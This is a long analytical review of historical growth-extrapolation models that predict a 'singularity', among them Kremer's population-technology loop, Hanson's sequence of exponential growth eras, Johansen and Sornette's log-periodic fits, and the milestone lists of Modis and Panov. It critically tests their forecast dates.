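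He also predicted population densities, after choosing the model's one free constant so that the Old World would come out right.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania, but it predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas. Matching the Old World also requires a constant of 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people, more than six times the slope of the regression. Kremer attributes part of this gap to the starting population, which may have been 10 million instead of 4 million, and to treating Africa south of the Sahara as fully connected to Eurasia.

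This is the better evidence that people cause ideas, because a theory in which technology accelerates on its own doesn't explain why Tasmania fell behind. But the comparison has only four or five cases. Large landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land area might matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. And the comparison cannot distinguish B = 1 from B = 0.5, so it is of little help in dating the Singularity.

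### How the demographic transition breaks the loop

Real populations cannot jump to whatever size technology allows. In the fuller version of his model, Kremer lets the population growth rate depend on income. At very low incomes, deaths exceed births. As income rises, population growth speeds up to a certain point. Beyond that, people have fewer children as they get richer, because an hour of childcare costs more in lost wages and parents invest more in each child's education.

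The end of hyperbolic growth follows from the model itself. To keep income constant when land's share is one third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology. But technology grows faster as population rises, while population growth has a maximum. Eventually population can't grow fast enough to use up the gains, and income starts to rise. Once income passes the level at which people start having fewer children, population growth slows. Kremer stresses that rising incomes cause this slowdown, without overpopulation or environmental collapse.

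Before the demographic transition, an invention produced more food, more food produced more people, and some of those people became inventors. After it, an invention makes people richer and they have fewer children. Output still funds research, so people keep finding new ideas, but more output no longer leads to more potential researchers. Kremer notes that without the transition, his equation would give an infinite population in finite time. If population levels off instead, and ideas stay as easy to find as in the simple model, technology grows exponentially and there is no singularity.

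Kremer offered this explanation after the fact. His own table showed that population growth had already fallen from 2.0% in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s, and he assumed that population growth rises and then falls with income because studies of fertility had found this pattern. Charles Jones, another growth economist, later derived it from parents' choices in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999). In his model, people divide their time between work and children. When wages are near subsistence, a raise lets people buy more and have more children. When wages are high, a raise mainly increases the pay they give up by spending time away from work, and births fall.

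### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) uses the broken loop to explain what happened to the world economy. He credits most of the ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, and calls the post "very speculative".

Alexander plots the time that world output took to double. The doubling times shrink along a nearly straight line for thousands of years, then stop shrinking around 1960. He thinks this happened because economic growth had depended on growth in the number of people who could have ideas. Industry made up for the missing people with machines, but "tractors can't invent things". Societies used to turn wealth into food, food into people and people into researchers, but a modern society has no reliable way to turn wealth into researchers. AI might provide one. If money can buy computers that do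 research, and the research makes more money, growth could be hyperbolic again, even if the AI is not much smarter than people. Alexander expects some other bottleneck to stop it eventually.

Most of this follows naturally from Kremer's model, although Alexander attributes the loop of people and ideas to von Foerster, who wrote about coalitions. The date is also a little early for population, because its growth rate was still above von Foerster's curve in 1968.

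The slowdown is real, but Alexander's graph exaggerates how abruptly the ancient trend ended. The horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so the six decades after 1960 take up as much room as the 3,500 years before them. On a hyperbola, the doubling time is proportional to the years left until the singularity, so it would fall to zero at the edge of this graph only if the singularity came in 2020. A hyperbola with its singularity in 2047 would also flatten out on the right-hand side, even though the trend had not changed. Alexander admits that 2020 is an arbitrary choice and says that a plot against the size of the economy shows a similar pattern.

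He also claims that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England would have extrapolated to a singularity in the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a wider spread. Extrapolating growth from about the year 0 to 500 puts the singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 puts it around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 puts it in the late twentieth century. The population fits do even worse. Nielsen's and Yakovenko's curves for early periods miss the twenty-first century by more than a thousand years.

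The AI half of the argument requires AI that replaces researchers rather than just helping them. Hyperbolic growth requires research to keep speeding up as people spend more on it, but Alexander, replying to a reader, wrote that if one AI doubles a researcher's progress, a second one won't triple it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) likewise count an AI workforce that restores increasing returns among the main drivers of explosive growth. But this argument only covers what would follow once such AI existed, and the population record doesn't show when that will be.

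Population alone also doesn't explain the slowdown. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, and world population has risen from 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion. If the model were right, technology should now be advancing almost three times as fast as in 1960, despite the demographic transition. It did not speed up like that over the rest of the twentieth century, so either something else changed or the model was wrong about how the growth of ideas depends on population.

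### If ideas get harder to find

Jones had already proposed a correction, which Kremer adopted in his general model. It replaces the equation for ideas with

growth rate of A = g × p / A^(1−φ)

The number φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, the existing level of technology makes no difference to the growth rate, as in the simple model. If φ is 0, each person adds a fixed amount to A, so the percentage gain shrinks as A grows. If φ is negative, each person adds a smaller amount as A grows.

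While population stays at subsistence, A is proportional to p^(1−α). Substituting this into the equation gives a population growth rate proportional to a power of p, and that power is

B = 1 − (1 − φ) × (1 − α)

With land's share again at one third, the outcomes are as follows.

| φ | Output creates more researchers | The number of researchers grows steadily | The number of researchers is constant |
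|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finite date, B = 1 | Growth accelerates, but with no finite date | Exponential growth |
| 0 | Finite date, B = 0.67 | Exponential growth | Growth slows towards zero |
| −2 | Exponential growth, B = 0 | Exponential growth | Growth slows towards zero |
| −3 | Growth slows, B = −0.33 | Exponential growth | Growth slows towards zero |

Ideas can get much harder to find without removing the singularity, as long as the feedback loop between population and technology is intact. Once the loop breaks, any φ below 1 stops the acceleration. A growing population then only keeps technology growing steadily, which fits the period since 1960 much better than the simple model does. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* similarly argues that, at present, this difficulty alone does not stop growth.

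A φ above 1 would give a finite date even with a constant population. Kremer rules this out because the growth rate would then have to rise by larger and larger amounts. Annual growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% over the nineteenth century, a gain of 1.5 points, and it certainly did not rise by more than that in the twentieth.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made the best-known measurements of φ's effects in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, comparing research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Effort was rising steeply everywhere, and progress per researcher was falling. Doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, they found that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every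 13 years.

That last figure, a halving every 13 years, is a fall of 5.3% a year. If technology grows by 2% a year, as Kremer assumes for modern economies, then 1 − φ is about 2.7, and with land's share at one third the formula gives a B of only 0.11. If technology grows by 1.5% a year, B is −0.19 and there is no singularity. But one third was a generous figure for land. Kremer also considers a version with capital in which land's share is one tenth, which raises B to 0.73 at 2% growth. If the loop were running today with everything growing at 2% a year, a B of 0.73 would put the singularity 68 years away, near the end of this century, and a B of 0.11 would put it 450 years away.

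Garfinkel similarly finds that a model of this kind may no longer be hyperbolic if one estimates a key parameter from recent data. Kremer's estimate, φ = 0.4, is much more favourable to a singularity, but he gets it only by letting each person become more inventive as population grows and by requiring the model to match both modern growth and B = 1 in the past. He therefore assumes the exponent one would want to estimate to date a singularity.

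Jones does not settle the question either, because he assumes that technical progress outruns the diminishing returns from fixed land, which in Kremer's version of the model is the same as assuming that B is above 0. His simulation also gives population a smaller role. The number of new ideas a year rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and help from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from property rights, which he defines as the share of output that rewards inventors. Jones introduced changes in that share to make the simulation match the population data, so the factor of 245 may include the effects of other causes that the model leaves out. Without the twentieth century's improvement in property rights, the simulated Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later. In his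 model, something like an industrial revolution is inevitable for a range of parameter values, but it could happen in a different century.

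## Hanson's 2000 forecast: a new growth era within a century

In Kremer's data, the population growth rate rose about fiftyfold when farming arrived, then only doubled by 1600. This looks more like a series of steps than a smooth curve, and the economist Robin Hanson based a forecast on that pattern. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, last revised December 2000) describes history as a few long eras of steady exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

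On this description, growth hardly accelerates most of the time. A century of steady growth would suggest that a hyperbolic trend has ended, but it would be little help in predicting whether another step is coming, because earlier eras were steady too.

### Three eras in two million years

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had derived the older ones from population figures, since income per person barely changed for most of history. Hanson's simplest model is a sum of several exponential terms. The faster-growing terms start out tiny, but each eventually overtakes the rest and sets the growth rate of the whole economy. A model with four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

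One of the four terms has a doubling time of 58 years and takes over in about 1730, but it matches no obvious way of life. It seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum. Hanson therefore preferred a second model, with three terms and an adjustable speed of transition. If x is the old economy and y the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

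When a = 1, this is the plain sum. When a is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever part is bigger, and when a is near zero, the change is very slow. In Hanson's fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming. The fit's average error is 1.7%.

| Era | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
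|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | 9.2 by 2000 |

The first row uses fossil data to track the size of the largest brains. Hanson included it because he saw this as the growth that mattered before there were people, though he warned that it isn't directly comparable with output.

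Industry's date of 2020 looks odd, and Hal Finney, a reader of the March 2000 draft, doubted that farming could still outweigh industry (Finney (2000), *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). Hanson explains the date by saying that the "old" economy must include much besides farming, and that the world is still in the middle of a long transition. World output was doubling about every 15 years in 2000, and in his model, this doubling time gradually shortens towards 6.3 years.

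### The arithmetic of the next era

Hanson assumes that each new era's speed-up and number of doublings come from the same distributions as those of earlier eras, so he uses past values as sample forecasts.

To estimate the next era's doubling time, we divide industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each of the past speed-ups. Farming's 246-fold speed-up gives 1.3 weeks, industry's 144-fold gives 2.3 weeks, and hunting's 152-fold gives a little over two weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times a year, which multiplies it by about 67 million.

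The forecast date depends on how long industry will take to complete as many doublings as an earlier era did. Hanson counts these doublings in two ways. The first measures how far total output has risen above what the older economy alone would have produced, which gives industry 9.2 doublings by 2000. The second counts doublings of the industrial part of the economy only after it becomes the larger part, so the count starts from zero in 2020.

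| If industry lasts as long as | Doublings | Next era, by total output | Next era, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 7.6 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 8.9 | 1996 | 2075 |
| Animal brains | 16 | 2072 | 2120 |

The last column is easy to check, since 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years take 48 years. In the column before it, the two dates based on human economies had already passed when Hanson wrote. The only date still in the future depends on the growth of animal brains.

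Hanson counts doublings instead of years because a new way of growing may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. A bigger economy may also have more chances to discover one. That explains why size might matter, but not why the next threshold should be about as many doublings away as the last. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes on Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI, finds no agreed account even of what set the two past transitions apart from everything else in history.

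Hanson nevertheless concluded that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century" (quoted by Roodman in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*). In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote more guardedly that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within that time. When he announced the March draft in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), he wrote that he was basically predicting a "singularity".

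### Five versions of the forecast

Hanson first announced the idea in a short message in June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. He restated it in a 2004 essay that Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008, and in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*.

| Version | Next era | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
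| May 2000 | Within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 2004 | Within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |
| 2008 | Already overdue, or about 2075 | A week to a month |
| *Testing My Growth Model* | Within a century or so | A month or less |

Animal brains went through sixteen doublings, and industry had completed about nine. The difference is about seven doublings, which at ten years each matches the 2004 window of seventy years. The seven-day figure seems to come from dividing six years by 300, which gives about seven days. Hanson's largest speed-up in that essay is 300, and it compares the growth of brains with the growth of the distance between galaxies.

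The 2008 figures are not quite consistent. Hanson gives past speed-ups of 60 to 250 and a current doubling time of 15 years, which would produce a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. A range of a week to a month requires the six-year doubling time instead, but with that figure the industrial speed-up was about 150, not 60. The date also assumes faster growth than today's, because six more doublings from 2008 would last until 2098 at 15 years each.

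In the 2004 essay, Hanson also describes how a new era might arrive if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. If world output grew by 6% in 2040, it would grow by 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. The economy would be growing sixfold in a year about four years after the first noticeable change.

Hanson argues that the cause of a new growth era would have to replace human labour, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, while energy, transport and manufacturing each account for much less. In 2008 he thought the best route was to scan human brains and copy them in computers. This argument about technology is separate from the record of past eras, which would be the same even if no such machine were possible.

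*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) gives a later date. It analyses the supply of and demand for investment, and finds that historical trends might lead to very fast growth in roughly another century and a half, around 2150. Finney asked how Hanson could reconcile his 2000 forecast with his earlier conclusion that a single technology was unlikely to push the world economy into such growth quickly.

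### Two or three past cases

The human economy has made two such transitions, and the step from brains to hunting makes three. Hanson calls the resulting estimate of the next growth rate "remarkably precise", but agreement among three numbers is weak evidence of precision. Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the past three, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four, so it has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the past three.

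The same reasoning applies to the date. Measured by total output, the industrial era has already outlasted two of the three earlier eras, so the odds are roughly even that it will outlast the third and continue beyond 2072. Counting from 2020, the chance of a new era is about one half by 2075 and three quarters by 2120. Both calculations assume that a faster era is possible. In the discussion of his own paper, Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps in the growth rate should make another more likely than not, but he does not say by when.

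We can also test the method on the previous transition. Someone in the farming era who expected farming to last as many doublings as hunting, 8.9, would have dated industry's takeover to about AD 3235, some 1,200 years after Hanson's date of 2020. Their forecast of industry's doubling time would have been much more accurate, since the two earlier speed-ups imply four to six years and the fitted value is 6.3. The error in the date is only 1.3 farming-era doublings, though, and at industry's pace the same number of doublings would take about eight years.

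Hanson tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold from then to 2000. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the three-term model, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put industry's takeover in 2060. He concluded that the timing is less reliable than the growth rates. But industry was already well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the models can forecast growth in an era that has already started, not that they can predict when one will start.

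The models can also be checked against growth since 2000. With Hanson's fitted constants, the three-term model implies 2.7-fold growth in output by 2019 and a current growth rate of nearly 6% a year. Output only doubled, according to Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Roodman's work. De Long's series includes a generous allowance for new kinds of goods, but even with the same allowance the increase would be about 2.3-fold. The four-term sum again fits better, since a 15-year doubling time implies 2.4-fold growth.

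The four-term sum gives a much vaguer forecast. Its sample doubling times for the next era are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, and its sample dates are 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The famous doubling time of about two weeks comes from the other model, which has done worse on both tests.

### Where an era begins

The number of eras depends on very sparse data. The March 2000 draft, whose results Finney reproduced, had two eras before farming. Output doubled every 1,367,000 years in the first era and every 130,000 years in the second, which began around 691,000 BC, so growth became only about ten times as fast. By May, Hanson had replaced three prehistoric population figures from a 1960 article with two newer ones, and the two eras merged into a single hunting era with a doubling time of 224,000 years.

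Hanson had good reason to prefer the newer figures of 10,000 people at 2 million BC and half a million at about 750,000 BC. But they are his only data before 10,000 BC, and two points are not enough to distinguish steady growth from a series of bursts and long pauses. If the tenfold speed-up had stayed in the sample, it would have given a doubling time of seven months for the next era, in addition to the two-week estimate from the later transitions. *Testing My Growth Model* proposes checking the single hunting era against archaeology.

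### Eight constants against three

Both of Hanson's models have eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has three (a date, a scale and an exponent). The five extra constants should improve the fit whether or not the model is closer to the truth, so the errors of 1.8% and 10% can't be fairly compared on their own. Roodman also complains that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never specified how random shocks enter the model, which makes it hard to say how much better a fit has to be to justify the extra constants.

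Paul Christiano argued in the same discussion that each extra parameter could have taken many values, which made any particular version of the three-era story less probable to begin with. He also saw no reason to consider sudden jumps more plausible in advance than continuous but erratic acceleration. He thought people take the eras seriously because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were distinct events. He added that the data after 1500, which are the best available, show growth speeding up continuously, and that three exponentials fit them terribly.

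Hanson's models do follow that period, but they use their extra constants to do it. One requires the unexplained 58-year era, and the other requires a transition so slow that it lasts for centuries. A theory of distinct eras is much less appealing if it has to treat the best-recorded part of history as a transition.

Garfinkel defended the eras on other grounds. Mobile foragers cannot accumulate much capital, farming economies could grow by clearing land and improving crops, and industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research. He saw no reason to expect a sum of exponentials to describe the change between such different economies, especially when crops from the Americas gave population a one-off boost after 1500. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. He found the case for a real break much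 stronger for farming than for industry. The forecast needs at least two comparable breaks, so there would be very little to extrapolate from without the industrial one.

### Repeating the step

Although the growth rate rises in steps in Hanson's model, it rises with output at nearly the same average pace as in Kremer's hyperbola, where the growth exponent B is 1. In Hanson's preferred fit, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and then the growth rate rose 246-fold. A smooth curve would need a B of 0.89 for its growth rate to rise that much over the same range of output. The step from farming to industry gives 0.94.

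Roodman argues that if the pattern can produce one new era, it can also produce the next, and that the eras become so short that the model leads to a singularity after all. The table assumes that every era lasts eight doublings and that growth in each is 150 times faster than in the last.

| Era | Doubling time | Length of era |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 6.3 years | 50 years |
| Next | 15 days | 4 months |
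| Second after industry | 2.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Third after industry | 1 minute | 8 minutes |

All the eras after industry together last about four months, however many there are, so the next transition and the singularity would have almost the same date.

Hanson thought an endless series of faster eras unreasonable, and expected growth to reach physical limits within at most a few decades of the next transition. Roodman accepts that growth may well come in episodes, but gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

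## Dates from stock indices and from lists of historical turning points

Hanson gave his figures for world output to Johansen and Sornette. He had seen separate eras in the figures, but they saw one long acceleration towards a single date, which they put at 2052, give or take ten years. They claimed that population, output and share prices all point to this date. They also used the United Nations' population figures and six stock indices, the longest of which was the Dow Jones from 1790. A foundation that studies cycles extended the Dow Jones backward to cover the years before 1896.

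### Dates tried by hand

Johansen and Sornette first plotted the logarithm of each series against the logarithm of the years left until a chosen date. If the series follows a power law with a singularity at that date, the points form a straight line whose slope gives the exponent k. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for world output and the stock indices. Later dates fitted the recent population figures better and the early ones worse.

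Yakovenko objects that Johansen and Sornette's trial dates were "arbitrarily selected". He reports exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for population, and argues that they are so close to 1 that there is no reason to prefer a general power law to a plain hyperbola. But he seems to have misread the table, which has no rows for population. Those three exponents are for a world stock index, with trial dates of 2040, 2050 and what is probably a misprint for 2060.

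The objection still counts against part of the paper. When Johansen and Sornette let the fit determine the date, it gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P, another index of American shares. They report that, among the economic series, only those two indices gave reliable results this way, because the data fluctuate a lot and have few points. For world output and the other four indices, they therefore have only the dates they tried by hand. The line for world output looks fairly straight whether the date is set to 2040, 2050 or 2060, so it can't single out 2050 and doesn't independently support their forecast.

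### Adding waves to the curve

The earlier date of 2052 comes from a curve with waves in it. With τ for the years left, the population formula becomes

N = τ^(−k) × [B + C × cos(ω × ln τ + φ)]

plus a constant that turned out to be about zero. (B, C and φ are just fitted constants here.) The cosine depends on the logarithm of the years left, so the waves get shorter as the singularity approaches. In the best fit ω is 6.3, which makes each wave about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If one crest came 1,000 years before the singularity, the next would come 369 years before it, then 136, then 50. Johansen and Sornette had already reported waves of this kind before stock market crashes and the breaking of materials under stress.

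The waves reduced the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date from 2078 to 2056. But the curve now had seven adjustable constants instead of four, fitted to about 18 population figures. A second solution with slightly different waves gave 2079.

Johansen and Sornette then checked how firm the date was by adding or removing a few figures and fitting the curve again.

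| Population figures used | Singularity | Years after the last figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 0 to 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 0 to 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 0 to 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 0 to October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |
| 1000 to 1998 | 2053 | 55 |
| 1250 to 1998 | 2059 | 61 |
| 1500 to 1998 | 2058 | 60 |

They set the first row aside because it disagreed with the others. The remaining seven fits, which use mostly the same figures, give dates from 2043 to 2062. The margin in their estimate of 2052 ± 10 is the spread of these dates.

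Removing the early centuries hardly changes the predicted date, but removing recent decades does. The fit that ends in 1999 puts the singularity 28 years later than the fit that ends in 1970. In both, the singularity is roughly 60 years after the end of the data, much as it would be if the population were growing at a steady rate. If the population had been following the curve, newer figures should have kept confirming the old date. Johansen and Sornette set aside the 1970 fit, but it deserved more attention because it is the only one made entirely from figures up to the peak in growth.

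### The Dow Jones

Johansen and Sornette fitted about 2,500 monthly values of the Dow Jones with a more complicated curve, whose waves can change frequency over time. Many versions of the curve fit about equally well. Johansen and Sornette kept five that satisfied certain limits, some of which came from their earlier work on crashes. These five gave singularities in 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007.

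The preferred date was 2053, which had the smallest error and the most reasonable constants. But its error was 0.23582, compared with 0.23584 for the 2046 version, so the two fit the data almost equally well. The agreement with population is less impressive because the same method also produced 2067 and two dates that have now passed.

The preferred curve also predicts that the Dow would rise from about 11,000 in early 2000 to 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The rise to 100,000 requires growth of about 15% a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Johansen and Sornette warned that the extrapolation becomes unreliable close to the singularity.

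### A change of regime

Why should population and the economy share a date at all? Johansen and Sornette offer a model in which research uses both existing technology A and capital K:

dA/dt = b × A^φ × K^β

Here φ has the same meaning as in Jones's correction to Kremer's model, and β measures how much research depends on capital. If capital were fixed, technology would reach infinity at a finite date only if φ were above 1. But better technology raises output, and people invest part of that output in more capital. With this feedback, a finite date requires only that φ + β be above 1, even if population is constant. For example, φ = 0.5 and β = 0.6 would be enough.

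This could get around the demographic transition, since equipment can do what extra people do in Kremer's model. But Johansen and Sornette did not measure φ or β, so their model shows how several series could share a singularity, but not whether they do or when it would come.

They also knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They explained this by comparing history to a coin spinning down on a table, which rattles faster and faster until friction stops the acceleration. The peak came about 80 years before the predicted date, a gap equal to 4% of the two thousand years they studied. They considered this close enough to suggest that the change of regime had already begun.

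Eighty years is a small part of two thousand years, but it is more than a third of the Dow Jones record. This reading also makes the forecast very hard to refute, since either faster or slower growth would support it. Johansen and Sornette list several things that might follow, including a severe recession, an economy in balance with nature, and the colonisation of other planets, but none involves AI.

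In a note added just before publication, Johansen and Sornette cite Nottale, Chaline and Grou, who had fitted similar waves to the dates of fourteen economic crises, from the Neolithic to a 1975 crisis in the United States. The fit gave 2080 ± 30, which Johansen and Sornette considered striking independent support. But someone had to choose which crises to include, and counting people doesn't require that kind of choice.

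### Turning points from the Milky Way to the Internet

The best-known forecasts of this second kind use lists of major events in the history of life and civilisation. The physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis compiled one such list in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), drawing on thirteen sets of milestones from scientific sources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a 27-entry version of it for a graph in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted the time from each event to the next, and the gaps shrank from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil called the trend exponential and did not calculate where it ended. He based his own date of 2045 mainly on computing power.

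In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. He converted the gaps between them into rates, so a gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 events a year. As the gaps shrink towards zero, the rate climbs towards infinity.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's trick to both lists and fitted a curve to each. For the list of Modis and Kurzweil he got

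events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This formula puts the singularity in 2029. It gives a rate of about one event a century in 1829, one every thousand years in the year 29, and one every billion years two billion years ago. Panov's list gave a rate of 1.886 / (2027 − t) events a year, where t is the year, which puts the singularity in 2027. The two curves account for 99.89% and 99.91% of the variation in the rates, and their dates are very close to von Foerster's.

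### Why the gaps shrink

This fit is less remarkable than it looks. On Korotayev's curve, the gap after an event is about half of the time left until the singularity. In Modis's list, the gap after each event is between 34% and 90% of the event's age in the year 2000. It could not have exceeded 100%, since the next event also had to happen before the list ended. Because the ages fall from 10 billion years to 50, a factor of 200 million, even gaps that varied randomly between a third and nine tenths of the age would give a fit of better than 99%.

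A list has this pattern whenever its author spreads the events evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that each one is, say, half as old as the last. There are good reasons to do this even if history does not accelerate, because we know the last few centuries in detail, while steps of similar importance in the Stone Age may have left no trace. The first five of Modis's events cover more than nine billion years, and the last five cover 534 years. If an author chose events purely in proportion to how recent they were, the gaps would shrink towards the time of writing, and people in any century would find a singularity close to their own lifetime.

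A list of turning points can't be used to distinguish a real acceleration from our better memory of recent events. The acceleration may still be real, since population and output did grow faster and faster for a long time, and those series measure the same thing in every century.

### How independent are the lists?

Korotayev at first had "serious doubts" about both lists, including how Modis and Panov chose and dated the events. He changed his mind because the lists agreed. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and cited no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and another 9 were Russian translations. Only one event has practically the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev illustrates the difference with the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, for which Modis lists ten events and Panov lists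 seven.

That is a fair argument that neither author copied the other, but those ancient events barely affect the date. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2059 changes the time left at the invention of agriculture by 0.3%, but the time left in 1950 by 38%. The date therefore depends on the last few gaps, and the two lists are very similar in recent times.

| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Agriculture, 9000 BC | Neolithic revolution, 10,000–7000 BC |
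| Wheel and writing, 2900 BC | First states and writing, 4000–3000 BC |
| Democracy and Buddha, 437 BC | Empires, Socrates and Buddha, 800–500 BC |
| Zero, fall of Rome, AD 560 | Start of the Middle Ages, 400–630 |
| Renaissance and printing, 1461 | Printing and manufacture, 1450–1550 |
| Steam engine, 1775 | Steam and electricity, 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | – |
| DNA, transistor and nuclear energy, 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
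| Internet and human genome, 1995 | End of the communist bloc, global information, 1991 |

Both authors put one event in 1950 and another in the early to mid 1990s, so the gaps between their last two events are 45 and 41 years. Under Korotayev's equations, these gaps alone would give singularities in 2042 and 2027. If Modis had dated his last event ten years later, the result would have been 2063. Two people educated in the twentieth century could easily agree on these events even if they used none of the same sources.

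The similarity between the constants, 2.054 and 1.886, is also not very surprising, because spreading 20 to 30 events evenly over this span on a logarithmic scale would give a constant between about 1.6 and 2.2.

Korotayev also relies on a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who found that the population grew about 2.8-fold between each pair of Panov's social revolutions. The gaps between revolutions shrank by a similar factor, 2.67. This match is consistent with Kremer's model, in which more people bring the next revolution sooner, but it would hold even if neither trend caused the other. If population is proportional to 1 over the years left until 2027, and the years left shrink by a factor of 2.67 from each event to the next, then population must grow 2.67-fold between events.

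### Five dates from two lists

The date also depends on how one fits the curve. Bellina and colleagues used the same two lists as Korotayev but forced each curve to match the last gap in its list.

| List | Who fitted it | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis and Kurzweil | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
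| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |

Part of the difference seems to come from a mistake. Bellina and colleagues count the ages in Modis's list back from 2020, although Modis counted from 2000, so the Internet milestone falls in 2015 instead of 1995. Counting from 2000 would move their date from 2058 to about 2038. That is still 22 years after the date they get from Panov's list, whereas Korotayev's two dates are two years apart.

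Bellina and colleagues conclude that estimating a reliable date is almost impossible because the result depends heavily on where the data end. Even their own margins are too narrow, since they measure only how precisely the data determine the curve once someone has chosen its form and endpoint. Their hyperbola for population has its singularity in 2084, with a margin of 0.6 years, while Yakovenko's has the same exponent and a singularity in 2030. Bellina and colleagues forced their curve through the population of 2020, when growth had already stopped following the hyperbola.

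Bellina and colleagues also warn against mistaking a coincidence for a successful prediction. An earlier fit by Korotayev put the singularity for output per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but they call this a coincidence. The fitted curve includes nothing about banks or debt, and some major event will usually fall within three years of any predicted date.

### Modis's S-curve

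Like Johansen and Sornette, Korotayev takes the date as a sign that the old trend is ending. He does not expect a singularity in the 2020s, and he thinks the long slowdown had already begun by the early 1970s. He still defended the analysis in a new version, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

Modis had reached a similar conclusion with a different curve. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by that time, which is the same quantity as Korotayev's event rate. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the list can be read either as the first half of an S-curve or as the approach to a singularity.

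On an S-curve the total levels off, so the pace of change rises to a peak and then falls. In 2002, Modis compared an S-curve with an exponential, chose the S-curve because of the fit and "common sense", and concluded that change was already at its fastest. Modis (2012) again expected a slowdown instead of a singularity. About twenty years after the first forecast, Modis published an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He noted that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033.

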